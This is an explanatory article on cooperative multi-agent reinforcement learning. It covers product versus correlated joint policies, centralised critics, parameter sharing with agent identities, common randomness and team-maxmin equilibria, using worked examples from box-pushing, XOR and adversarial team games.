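# Correlated behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning: independent policies, non-stationarity and centralised critics

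## How several agents are trained on one task

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots, game characters or machine controllers, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In the cooperative form, all the agents work for one team reward. Each agent usually has its own decision rule and picks its action without knowing what the others are picking at that moment. This lets the agents act without communicating, but it makes some patterns of joint behaviour impossible and others hard to learn. To make learning easier, researchers often train the agents with a *centralised critic*, a shared estimate of how well the whole team is doing. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

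### Two robots and a box

In *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, Seuken and Zilberstein (2012) turned an old robotics problem into a benchmark with exact numbers. Two robots must push a box too heavy for either of them alone, on a grid that also holds two small boxes. The *state* is the full situation, here the positions of the robots and boxes, and the smallest version of the task has 100 states. A robot has no access to the state and receives only an *observation* of what is directly in front of it: an empty field, a wall, the other robot, a small box or the large box.

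At every step, each robot chooses one of four *actions*: turn left, turn right, move forward or stay. An action works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The large box moves only if both robots push it at the same time. The team receives a single number as its *reward*. Each step subtracts 0.1 per robot, and a robot that runs into a wall or a box it cannot move subtracts 5. A small box in the goal area adds 10, and the large box adds 100.

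The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the robots bring the large box home on their third step without a collision, the rewards are −0.2, −0.2 and 99.8. The return is 99.4 without discounting and about 80.5 with γ = 0.9. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action given what the agent has observed. Learning aims to find policies with a high expected return. In the 100-state version, robots that act at random collect −8.30 on average over ten steps. Seuken and Zilberstein's planning algorithm, which was given all the task's probabilities, found policies with an expected return of 189.32.

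The algorithms rely mostly on the *action value*, written Q, which is the expected return if the team takes a certain combination of actions now and follows its policies afterwards. Suppose both robots face the large box, one joint push will bring it home, and the task ends after this step. If both push, both moves succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With probability 0.18 only one of them succeeds, and that robot runs into a box it cannot move. The action value is therefore 81 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 79.9. If one robot pushes while the other stays, it is −4.7, and if both stay it is −0.2.

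Researchers write tasks of this kind as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. The definition lists:

- a set of agents, and for each agent a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a set of states, with the probabilities of the starting state;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all agents;
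- an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations;
- one reward function for the whole team;
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. A single observation is seldom enough to determine what an agent should do, since many positions on the grid have a wall in front of them, so agents usually act on their *history*, meaning their own observations and actions so far. Amato (2024) writes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. In a Markov game, by contrast, each agent has its own reward and, in the basic form, sees the state. Littman (1994) applied this model to two agents with opposite goals in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement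 Learning*.

### One policy per agent

A *joint policy* gives the probability of every combination of the agents' actions. In cooperative learning it nearly always has the *product form*:

π(a₁, …, aₙ | o₁, …, oₙ) = π₁(a₁ | o₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | oₙ)

Here aᵢ is the action of agent i, and oᵢ is what that agent has observed, including its history. If robot 1 pushes with probability 0.6 and robot 2 with probability 0.5, both push with probability 0.3. The actions are independent only given the observations. Two robots that both turn whenever they see a wall will often turn together, because they often see a wall at the same time. A joint policy that cannot be written as such a product is a *correlated policy*.

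The joint policy is written as a product of separate policies partly to keep it small. If each of n agents has |A| actions, there are |A|ⁿ combinations of actions. Two robots with four actions each have 16 combinations, and ten have 1,048,576. Ten separate policies need only 40 probabilities for any one set of observations. The number of combinations doesn't always grow with the number of agents, however. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, an online note, gives the example of a designer who divides a fixed list of 1,000 action components, with k options each, among N agents. There are k¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations whatever N is.

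The other reason is that an agent may not have access to what the others observe. A robot at one end of the box cannot base its push on the other robot's sensor unless a fast and reliable channel connects them. *ACPO* (2026) names power grids and traffic signals as systems that generally cannot be controlled from one centre.

Even when the policy is split between agents, the best one is hard to find. Over three steps, a box-pushing robot can meet 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 observation histories. With four actions for each, it has 4³¹ deterministic policies, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, and the pair of robots has the square of that. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000) that no algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time, even with very few agents. An exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential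 time in the worst case. Learning methods therefore improve a policy step by step instead of solving for the best one.

### How a policy improves

*Policy gradient* methods give the policy adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and move them in the direction that raises the expected return J:

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h) ]

E averages over the histories h and actions a that the current policy produces. The term ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction that moves the parameters to make action a more likely after history h. Multiplying it by Q makes the update strongly favour actions with high values and makes actions with negative values less likely. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, uses the return of a sampled episode in place of Q.

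The policy gradient uses the logarithm of the joint policy, which turns the product of the agents' policies into a sum, log π₁ + … + log πₙ. Only one term of that sum contains agent i's parameters, so each agent can follow its own part of the team's gradient. Amato traces this result to Peshkin and colleagues, who showed in 2000 that agents learning simultaneously from the same episodes follow the same gradient as a joint learner of the same product policy, and reach a local optimum.

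Gradient estimates from sampled returns are noisy, and subtracting a *baseline* from the returns reduces the noise. If two actions bring returns of 100 and 102, the updates push the probabilities of both strongly upwards, and the small difference between them emerges only after many samples. With a baseline of 101, the pushes become −1 and +1. The baseline may depend on the history, but as long as it doesn't depend on the action, it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities always add up to 1 and the baseline's contributions therefore cancel out.

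An *actor-critic* method learns the baseline along with the policy. The policy is the *actor*. The *critic* is a second learned function, V(h), which estimates the return to expect from history h onwards. After each step the actor's parameters change as follows, where α is the step size, r the reward and h′ the history one step later:

θ ← θ + α [ r + γV(h′) − V(h) ] ∇ log π(a | h)

Strictly, a discount factor belongs in front of the bracket, but common implementations leave it out. The bracket measures how much better the outcome was than the critic had estimated. If V(h) is 50, the reward is −0.2, V(h′) is 60 and γ is 0.9, the bracket equals 3.8, and the action becomes more likely. On average the bracket equals Q(h, a) − V(h), the *advantage* of the action. The learner also uses the bracket to correct the critic. An actor-critic learner can update at every step, whereas REINFORCE must wait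 for the end of the episode.

Some methods also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which training draws at random. It became standard with deep Q-networks, which learn action values with a neural network and then choose the action with the highest value. Drawing steps at random stabilises the network's training. REINFORCE cannot simply reuse old episodes, because it averages over the behaviour of the current policy. Replay causes a further problem for teams, because old steps record partners who behaved differently from the present ones.

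### Who has which information, and when

Researchers commonly sort algorithms into three groups by the information they use in training and in execution, as *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) does for the upkeep of engineering systems.

| Arrangement | Information in training | Information in execution | Joint policy |
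|---|---|---|---|
| Fully centralised controller | everything the agents observe and do | all agents' observations | any, including correlated ones |
| Independent learners | each agent's own observations and actions, and the team reward | own observations | product form |
| Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) | anything useful, such as the others' actions or the true state | own observations | product form |

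A centralised controller treats the two robots as a single agent, so any single-agent method can train it. Its policy need not be a product of separate policies for each robot, so their actions can be correlated. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) uses the centralised controller as a benchmark, because no team of separately acting agents can do better than the best one. However, a centralised controller needs constant communication and must handle every combination of the robots' actions.

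Independent learners each run a single-agent algorithm and treat the other agents as part of the environment, so the environment changes as those agents learn. This is the only option when agents must learn in the field, without a simulator or other training phase in which they can pool information.

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) lies between the two and is the most common arrangement. Typically, a centralised critic that receives every agent's observations and actions trains actors that use only local observations. The actors don't need the critic after training. MADDPG and COMA made the idea popular. MADDPG's critic takes in all agents' actions, and COMA gives each agent its own baseline by averaging over that agent's possible actions while keeping the other agents' actions fixed.

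Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls the idea of CTDE "quite vague", knows of no formal definition, and counts as CTDE any use of information in training that the agents will lack later. That includes training a centralised policy first and splitting it up afterwards. *ACPO* is stricter and requires the joint policy to be a product of the agents' individual policies during training as well. Usage also varies for *parameter sharing*, where all agents use one network. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "centralized" training and contrasts it with using separate networks. A shared network needs less data but does not specialise in each agent's role. Separate networks specialise better, but they usually need more training and their number grows with the team.

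*Coordination Matters* (2026) compared nine methods drawn from all three arrangements and found that no single arrangement was best on all of return, task completion and coordination efficiency.

### What a policy class contains and what a learning rule finds

A *policy class* is the set of joint policies that a design can represent. The product form can represent any deterministic joint policy, with each factor putting probability 1 on one action. Amato notes that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic joint policy, so a team that maximises one shared reward, with each agent acting on its own observations, loses nothing by using a product. The product form cannot represent correlated randomness, which matters for other aims.

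Learning can still miss the best policy in the class. In the example of the two robots and the large box, if robot 2 never pushes, robot 1 gets −4.7 by pushing and −0.2 by staying, so it learns to stay. The same holds for robot 2, even though the class contains the policy in which both push, worth 79.9. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, distinguish a *globally optimal* joint policy from a *person-by-person optimal* one, which no agent can improve by changing alone. Both robots staying put is optimal only in the person-by-person sense. This outcome is easy to escape, though, because robot 1 gains from pushing as soon as robot 2 pushes more than about 5 per cent of the time.

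Sinha and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose a or b. The team gets 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 if they differ. The agents take turns switching to the best reply to the other's current policy. If both begin by choosing a with probability 0.9, agent 1's expected payoff is 0.8 for a and −8.4 for b, so it switches to always choosing a. Agent 2 does the same, and the team stays at 2. If both begin by choosing a with probability 0.1, the same procedure ends at 6. The two runs use the same policy class and learning rule and differ only in their starting point.

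Better information in training does not necessarily help the team out of such a trap. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a task related to the box task, in which two agents can push a heavy box to a near goal for a reward of 10 or to a far goal for 100. Separate policies can easily represent the better solution, in which both agents head for the far goal, but the agents settled for the near goal with either local critics or a centralised critic.

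## Two agents that must choose different actions

Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, used a meal to illustrate randomness that the product form cannot represent. One controller picks the drink, vodka or milk, and another picks the food, pickles or cereal. The ideal diet is vodka with pickles at 10 per cent of meals and milk with cereal at the other 90 per cent. A single controller that picks whole meals can produce this diet exactly, but two independent controllers can't. If one picks vodka with probability 0.1 and the other picks pickles with probability 0.1, then 1 per cent of meals are vodka with pickles, 81 per cent are milk with cereal, and the other 18 per cent are vodka with cereal or milk with pickles.

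Peshkin and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that this mixture is better than sticking to one meal. This assumption matters because if each meal brought a fixed reward, the team would do best to serve the better one every day, and independent controllers can do that without mismatches.

### The XOR game

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse one of the smallest possible coordination problems, the XOR game. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2 once, without observing anything. The team gets a reward of 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. XOR is short for "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

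| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | 1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that agent 1 chooses action 1, and q the probability that agent 2 does. Under a product policy the four outcomes have these probabilities:

P(1,2) = p(1 − q)  and  P(2,1) = (1 − p)q

P(1,1) = pq  and  P(2,2) = (1 − p)(1 − q)

The two probabilities in the upper line multiply to p(1 − p)q(1 − q), and so do the two in the lower line. Every product policy therefore satisfies P(1,2) × P(2,1) = P(1,1) × P(2,2). A policy that puts probability ½ on each solution gives ¼ on the left and 0 on the right, so it cannot be a product policy.

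A product policy that gives the two solutions equal probability earns at most 0.5, which is what two agents get by tossing separate coins. If each solution has probability x, the two failures share the remaining 1 − 2x, so the product of their probabilities is at most ((1 − 2x)/2)². Under a product policy, that product equals x², so x is at most ¼.

The team does not need to treat them evenly, though. If agent 1 always takes action 1 and agent 2 always takes action 2, the reward is 1 every time. This is a deterministic product policy, with p = 1 and q = 0.

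Separate learners can also find an optimal solution. If agents 1 and 2 choose action 1 with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is p + q − 2pq, so a small rise in p changes the reward at the rate 1 − 2q, and a small rise in q at the rate 1 − 2p. From p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the rates are 0.2 and −0.2, so agent 1 moves towards action 1 and agent 2 away from it until they reach p = 1 and q = 0. From p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, they reach the opposite solution. At p = q = 0.5, both rates are zero and the expected reward stays at 0.5. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies trained by policy gradient can still learn an optimal solution, relying on earlier results that the noise in sampled gradients pushes learners off points like this one.

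The game does cause trouble for *value-decomposition* methods, which score each agent's actions separately but train the scores together, so that each agent's highest-scoring action is part of the best joint action. If agent 1 scores action 1 above action 2, no joint action where it plays 2 can be rated best, so (2,1) gets too low a value. If each agent scores its two actions equally, all four joint actions must be rated equally good. Fu and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot represent the payoffs of the XOR game. A team with these wrong values could still pick (1,2) and earn 1, so the theorem about value estimates does not imply that the team will play badly.

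### Why a shared coin adds nothing

Now suppose both agents see the same coin flip. On heads, agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 2. On tails they swap. Each solution is played half the time and the agents never choose the same action, so this is a correlated policy, and it earns 1. Each of the two deterministic policies it switches between also earns 1.

The coin is an example of *common randomness*, a random signal that all agents see and can condition on, and that carries no information about the state or anyone's observations. Write ω for the value of the signal. For each ω, the agents follow some product policy πω, so the policy as a whole is a weighted average of product policies:

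π(a₁, …, aₙ | o₁, …, oₙ) = Σω Pr(ω) × π₁(a₁ | o₁, ω) × … × πₙ(aₙ | oₙ, ω)

The signal has no effect on the task itself, so the expected return J is the same weighted average of the returns of the product policies:

J(π) = Σω Pr(ω) J(πω) ≤ the largest J(πω)

An average cannot exceed its largest term. If the signal picks with equal probability among three product policies worth 4, 7 and 5, the team averages 5.33. It could get 7 by agreeing beforehand on the second policy and ignoring the signal.

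The best πω may still be random, because each agent may randomise privately. The same reasoning removes this randomness. Each agent can draw its random choices before the task starts, one for each history it might meet. It then follows a deterministic plan, and the team's expected return is an average over combinations of plans. At least one combination does as well as the average. Each plan in it uses only its own agent's history, so the combination is a deterministic product policy that works with private observations.

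Deshpande and Kulkarni prove this in *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (2022) for teams that act once, with each member using a private observation. *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* (2019) gives the geometric version. The policies available with common randomness form a convex set whose corners are the deterministic product policies, and the expected cost is linear, so it reaches its minimum at a corner. Amato notes that tasks with many steps also have a deterministic optimum. This is an older result, and *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) credits the finite-horizon case to Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008). The inequality requires a reward function that does not change with the team's policy. If an opponent adapts to that policy, common randomness can help the team.

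Correlating agents' actions also does not raise the best expected reward when rewards are submodular, meaning they have diminishing returns, even if they do not add up step by step. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026) prove this in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*. In their example, a fleet of drones watches a road network, and a second drone over the same road at the same moment adds nothing. They treat the positions and past movements of the whole fleet as one state. In each state, the expected return is a weighted average over joint actions, so some single joint action does at least as well as any mixture, and each drone can play its own part of it. Working back from the last step gives a deterministic policy for the whole task.

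Their proof does not use the diminishing returns, but it requires every drone to know where all the others are and have been. That is a strong assumption for a team acting on local information. Under this assumption, the lemma covers every kind of correlation, including kinds that no shared coin could produce.

The argument about plans made in advance holds only if the agents have enough memory. If they see a new coin flip at every step, fixing the flips at their best values gives each agent a timetable, which it can follow only if it can count steps. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) shows that when agents have a fixed number of memory states, a shared signal that is independent of the task can raise the team's value. It also proves that, from a given starting state, agents with more memory can always match that value without the signal. In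 its example, doubling each agent's memory is enough, but it leaves open how much extra memory agents need in general. Likewise, in the diet example at the start of the section, controllers without memory must produce mismatches, but two controllers that count the days can serve vodka with pickles on every tenth day and milk with cereal on the other nine.

Some correlated policies pass no information between agents but cannot be produced by shared randomness. Deshpande and Kulkarni give each of two agents a noisy reading of a hidden bit and take the XOR of their actions as the team's guess. With common randomness, such as shared random numbers on ordinary computers, the team can do no better than to have one agent always play 0 while the agent with the more accurate sensor determines the guess. Agents that measure entangled quantum particles can do strictly better for some sensor accuracies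 and costs.

### When the team lacks information

A shared signal can lower a team's expected cost when it carries information. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (Meshram, 2021) compares two kinds of outside helper. A coordinator mixes the members' actions at random, without knowing the situation, and cannot lower the team's expected cost. A counsellor sees what every member has observed and sends them all a common message, which can lower it. Both helpers make the members' actions correlated, but the gain comes from the information in the counsellor's message.

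The central theoretical claim of *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) is that some Dec-POMDPs have deterministic optimal joint policies that no product policy can represent. The proof in the appendix begins with a game in which two agents receive a reward of 1 for choosing the same action. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that separate policies solve this game. They then add a state s, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which neither agent observes, and reward the team only if both agents choose the action equal to s. A policy that observes s receives an expected reward of 1, whereas separate policies receive at most ½, but this gap comes from the agents' lack of information about s rather than from the product form.

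A correlated policy would do no better. A joint policy's expected reward is half the sum of the probabilities it gives to (0,0) and (1,1), so it cannot exceed ½. A centralised controller that pooled both agents' observations would also get ½, since neither observation contains any information about s. The proof therefore assumes an optimal policy with access to s, which neither agent can see. The gap of ½ is the value of knowing s, and none of it comes from the product form.

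Centralised control outperforms separate control when agents observe different things and the best joint action depends on all their observations. Gupta and colleagues use one such task in their experiments. Suppose there are six drones, each of which knows only its own battery level, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The team succeeds if the two drones with the fullest batteries climb and the other four stay put. A controller with all six readings succeeds every time.

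Without the others' readings, each drone can climb when its own level is above ⅔. Exactly two drones are above that line with probability 15 × (⅓)² × (⅔)⁴ = 0.329, and they are then the right two. The team can instead appoint two drones in advance, so that exactly two always climb, but they are the right pair only one time in fifteen. A shared coin cannot improve on the best deterministic policies, for the reason already given. If the drones broadcast their six battery levels, the right two could climb every time.

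### Teams whose members are copies of each other

The deterministic solution to the XOR game assigns the agents different actions, so it works only if they can behave differently. With parameter sharing and the same input for both agents, p = q and the expected reward becomes 2p(1 − p). Fu and colleagues prove that the maximum is 0.5, at p = 0.5. If the shared policy is deterministic, the agents always choose the same action and earn 0.

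A shared policy does worse as the number of agents grows. In the *permutation game*, n agents each choose one of n actions and earn 1 only if all the choices differ. Agents with fixed, distinct roles succeed every time. Suppose instead that the agents sample independently from a shared policy that gives the actions probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. They can divide the actions among themselves in n! ways, each with probability p₁ × … × pₙ. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this product is largest when they all equal 1/n. The agents therefore succeed with probability at most n!/nⁿ, which is 0.5 for two agents, 6/27 (22 per cent) for three, 24/256 (9.4 per cent) for four and less than 0.04 per cent for ten.

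Fu and colleagues trained separate policies on the four-agent game, and these settled on one of its 24 solutions. Autoregressive policies, in which agents choose in order and see the earlier choices, learned all 24. Both have the same expected reward, so the gain is in variety.

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an even steeper loss. An even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 only if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse. The best shared policy reaches a fraction 2/2ⁿ of the optimum, or 0.2 per cent for ten agents. Much of this loss arises because the reward fixes which agents belong to each half. If any even split counted, ten identical agents tossing fair coins would succeed about 25 per cent of the time (252 of 1,024 cases).

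The same assumption of identical agents explains the failure rate of nearly 65 per cent that Gupta and colleagues report for a task in which exactly two of five drones must climb to relay a signal. If each drone climbs independently with probability p, the chance that exactly two do is 10p²(1 − p)³. This chance is highest at p = 0.4, where it is 0.3456. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the team fails this often "despite optimal independent policies", and they call this a limit of representation.

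The formula uses one p for all five drones, but independent policies may have five different ones. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the others never do, exactly two climb every time. Even with probabilities of 0.9 for two drones and 0.1 for the other three, the team succeeds about 63 per cent of the time. The maximum of 34.56 per cent applies to five copies of one policy with identical inputs, just as 0.5 is the maximum for two such copies in the XOR game, where exactly one of two agents must choose action 1.

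If the drones act independently and exactly two always climb, the same two must climb whenever the observations are the same. The number of climbers has variance p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p₅(1 − p₅), where pᵢ is the probability that drone i climbs. For the number to be two every time, this variance must be zero, so every probability must be 0 or 1. Varying the pair at random while still sending up exactly two drones would require correlation, but it would earn no extra reward in this task.

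### Telling the agents apart

One remedy is to give the agents separate networks. Another is to keep one network and add an input that identifies which agent is acting. The shared parameters can then produce a different policy for each agent, and a large enough network can represent the fixed roles that solve the XOR game.

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, break the tie with random numbers instead. At every step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. Each agent's network ignores teammates with lower numbers, so identical networks compute different things. This method succeeded every time in the XOR game, while the baselines without random numbers stayed near 0.5.

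The result is consistent with the proof that common randomness adds nothing, because the best deterministic policy in that proof gives the agents different roles, and identical agents cannot use it. A plain shared coin would not help them either. Both would see the same outcome and use the same action probabilities, so their success rate would be at most 0.5 whether the coin landed heads or tails. The method of Patil and colleagues works because every agent knows which of the numbers is its own, but it requires a round of communication before each action. A team whose members have fixed identities gets the same reward without this communication.

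Random ranks are more useful when the size of the team changes. On simulated control tasks, a policy that Patil and colleagues trained with four agents also worked in teams of two to eight. But in the permutation game, a policy trained with two agents and three actions failed with three agents.

Fu and colleagues tested the effect of agent identities in Bridge, a game that spreads the XOR problem over many steps. Two agents start on opposite sides of a bridge with room for one and must swap places, so one has to step aside. At each step they receive a penalty that grows with their distance from their goals. Separate networks and a shared network with an identity input both reached the best possible score of −0.48, while a shared network without identities scored −0.64. Two value-decomposition methods, QMIX and QPLEX, scored −1.18 and −1.48, so their difficulty with XOR-like payoffs did hurt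 their performance on this task.

They ran the same comparison on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles from a strategy game in which each unit is an agent. Most maps are named after the units in them, so on 5m_vs_6m five marines fight six. The table shows the median percentage of battles won over six training runs.

| Map | Shared network with identity | Shared network, no identity | Separate networks |
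|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100.0 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| 2s3z | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 100.0 | 96.7 | 93.8 |
| 3s5z | 96.9 | 95.2 | 80.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 42.3 | 37.8 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 35.3 | 44.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 96.9 | 86.5 | 78.4 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 92.6 | 82.2 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 13.0 |

The identity input raised the win rate on 5m_vs_6m from 35.3 to 89.1 per cent. The other large gap was on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but the results with identity there had a standard deviation of 34 points between runs. On the remaining eight maps the identity input added at most about ten points, and on MMM2 the network without it did slightly better. Units in these battles stand in different places and have different health, so they seldom have identical observations. That probably explains why removing the identity input usually makes little difference.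 The large gain on 5m_vs_6m may therefore come from giving units lasting roles as much as from breaking ties between them.

Separate networks can represent every policy that a shared network can, with or without identities, so the class of policies cannot explain why they lost badly on several maps. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to the size of the models, and note that the losses occur on maps with many agents. Team size explains only part of the pattern, though. Separate networks won 99.1 per cent of battles with nine units on 1c3s5z and 11.4 per cent with six units on 6h_vs_8z, so the difficulty of the battle seems to matter too. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) contains the same figures for shared and separate networks, to the decimal, so the two papers should be counted as one set of runs on this point.

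In simulated football, by contrast, separate networks often did better than a shared network with agent identities. Fu and colleagues found that separate networks won 92.4 per cent of the time in an easy counter-attack scenario, against 79.5 per cent for the shared network, and 78.8 against 66.6 per cent in a run, pass and shoot drill. They advise always including the agent's identity in the input, and trying separate networks when the team is small.

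Identity also affects how steadily agents learn. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when independent learners had no identity inputs, the variance of their value-prediction errors peaked early, much as it did with identities, but then kept fluctuating. According to the paper, agents with the same policy all update in the same direction, so small disturbances reinforce each other.

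## Teams that must randomise together

The proof that common randomness adds nothing does not hold when the opponent adapts to the team. Teammates who cannot correlate their actions then get less reward than they would with common randomness.

### Two coins and a guesser

Two teammates each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, and an opponent guesses heads or tails. The team gets 1 if its coins match and the opponent guessed the other side, and 0 otherwise. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, solves this game with the labels of the opponent's two actions swapped, so that the team wins when both coins and the guess all match.

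Let p and q be the probabilities that the teammates show heads. The opponent knows p and q but cannot see the coins. If the opponent guesses tails, the team wins with probability pq. If the opponent guesses heads, it wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The opponent picks whichever guess is worse for the team, so the team can count only on

min( pq, (1 − p)(1 − q) )

The two terms multiply to p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Each factor is at most ¼, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller term is at most ¼. Teammates reach this limit when they each toss a fair coin independently.

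If the teammates share one hidden coin flip and both show its result, they win half the time whichever side the opponent guesses. No policy can guarantee a higher win rate, because an opponent who guesses at random will correctly guess the side of any matching pair half the time.

Always showing heads is worth 0 once the opponent knows the plan, and so is always showing tails. Choosing between the two plans with a shared coin flip is worth ½, because the opponent must choose one guess against both. The result of the flip has to stay secret, because an opponent who sees it can reply to each plan separately, and the team is back to at most ¼.

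The order of commitment also matters for teammates who act separately. If the opponent must first announce a probability of guessing heads, the best announcement is ½, and the teammates can then earn ½ by both showing heads. The order makes no difference in an ordinary game between two players with opposite payoffs, or for a team with a shared coin, which gets ½ either way. Training against a frozen opponent who guesses at random will therefore not reveal the weakness of separate policies. The teammates can earn ½ against that opponent by always showing heads, but they then earn 0 against one who notices.

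### What independence costs a team

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the standard solution for teammates who cannot correlate. A *team-maxmin equilibrium* is the product policy with the highest payoff that the team can guarantee against an opponent who replies as well as possible. The teammates may agree on their policies in advance, but each makes its random draws alone. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) recalls two of their results: the value of this equilibrium is unique, and no Nash equilibrium of the game is better for the team. (In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing policy alone.)

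Some Nash equilibria are much worse. If both teammates always show heads and the opponent always guesses heads, the team gets 0, and neither teammate can do better by switching to tails alone because their choices would no longer match. This is the same person-by-person trap that caught the box-pushing robots, except that here an opponent keeps the team in it.

*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) measures what a team loses by acting independently. The *price of uncorrelation* is the value of the best correlated policy divided by the value of the best product policy. With n players, counting the opponent, and m actions each, this ratio never exceeds mⁿ⁻². The proof builds a product policy from the correlated one. One teammate keeps its action probabilities from the correlated policy, and each of the others chooses evenly among the actions it sometimes takes under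 that policy.

The bound is tight in a game where the team scores only if all n players, including the opponent, choose the same action. A correlated team picks one of the m actions at random and plays it together, which succeeds with probability 1/m. If each teammate independently picks an action at random, the team succeeds with probability 1/mⁿ⁻¹. With four teammates and ten actions, the correlated team succeeds one time in 10 and the independent team one time in 10,000.

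In most games, teammates lose less by randomising independently. Basilico and colleagues also generated games with random payoffs, and with two teammates the ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. With four teammates it stayed close to 1. Independent randomisation hurts a team badly when the payoff depends on an exact match that the opponent can spoil, and random payoffs rarely have that structure. Among the structured games they tried, correlation mattered more as the number of actions rose only in a model of price competition between firms.

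Independence also makes the best policy harder to compute. A correlated team acts as one player choosing joint actions, so a linear programme can find its best policy, although the programme grows exponentially with the number of teammates. Finding the best product policy is a non-convex problem, and even approximating its value to within a small fixed error is hard.

In games with many steps, the team can draw a joint plan just before play that covers every situation each member may meet, and each member then follows its own part. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) calls a probability distribution over such plans a *coordinated strategy*. Farina pictures the plans in sealed envelopes and gives colluding poker players and bridge partners as examples. Teammates who can all read the same clock can choose the same envelope without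 exchanging a message, by feeding the time into the same random number generator. Each agent still acts on its own observations, so execution stays decentralised, but the opponent must not be able to reproduce the generator's output.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) relates a team that must randomise together to a single player with imperfect recall. A teammate who did not see what another saw is like a player who has forgotten it, and the team's correlated strategies correspond to that player's probability distributions over complete plans.

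### Agents with different interests

Correlation can also help agents who are neither teammates nor enemies. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The table shows driver 1's payoff first.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1 drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on. In a third, each randomises, driving on with probability ⅓. Swerving then has an expected payoff of ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 14/3, and driving on has the same expected payoff, ⅔ × 7 = 14/3 (about 4.67), so neither driver has a reason to change.

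The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a broader solution concept, the *correlated equilibrium*. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) defines it through a mediator who draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying its recommendation.

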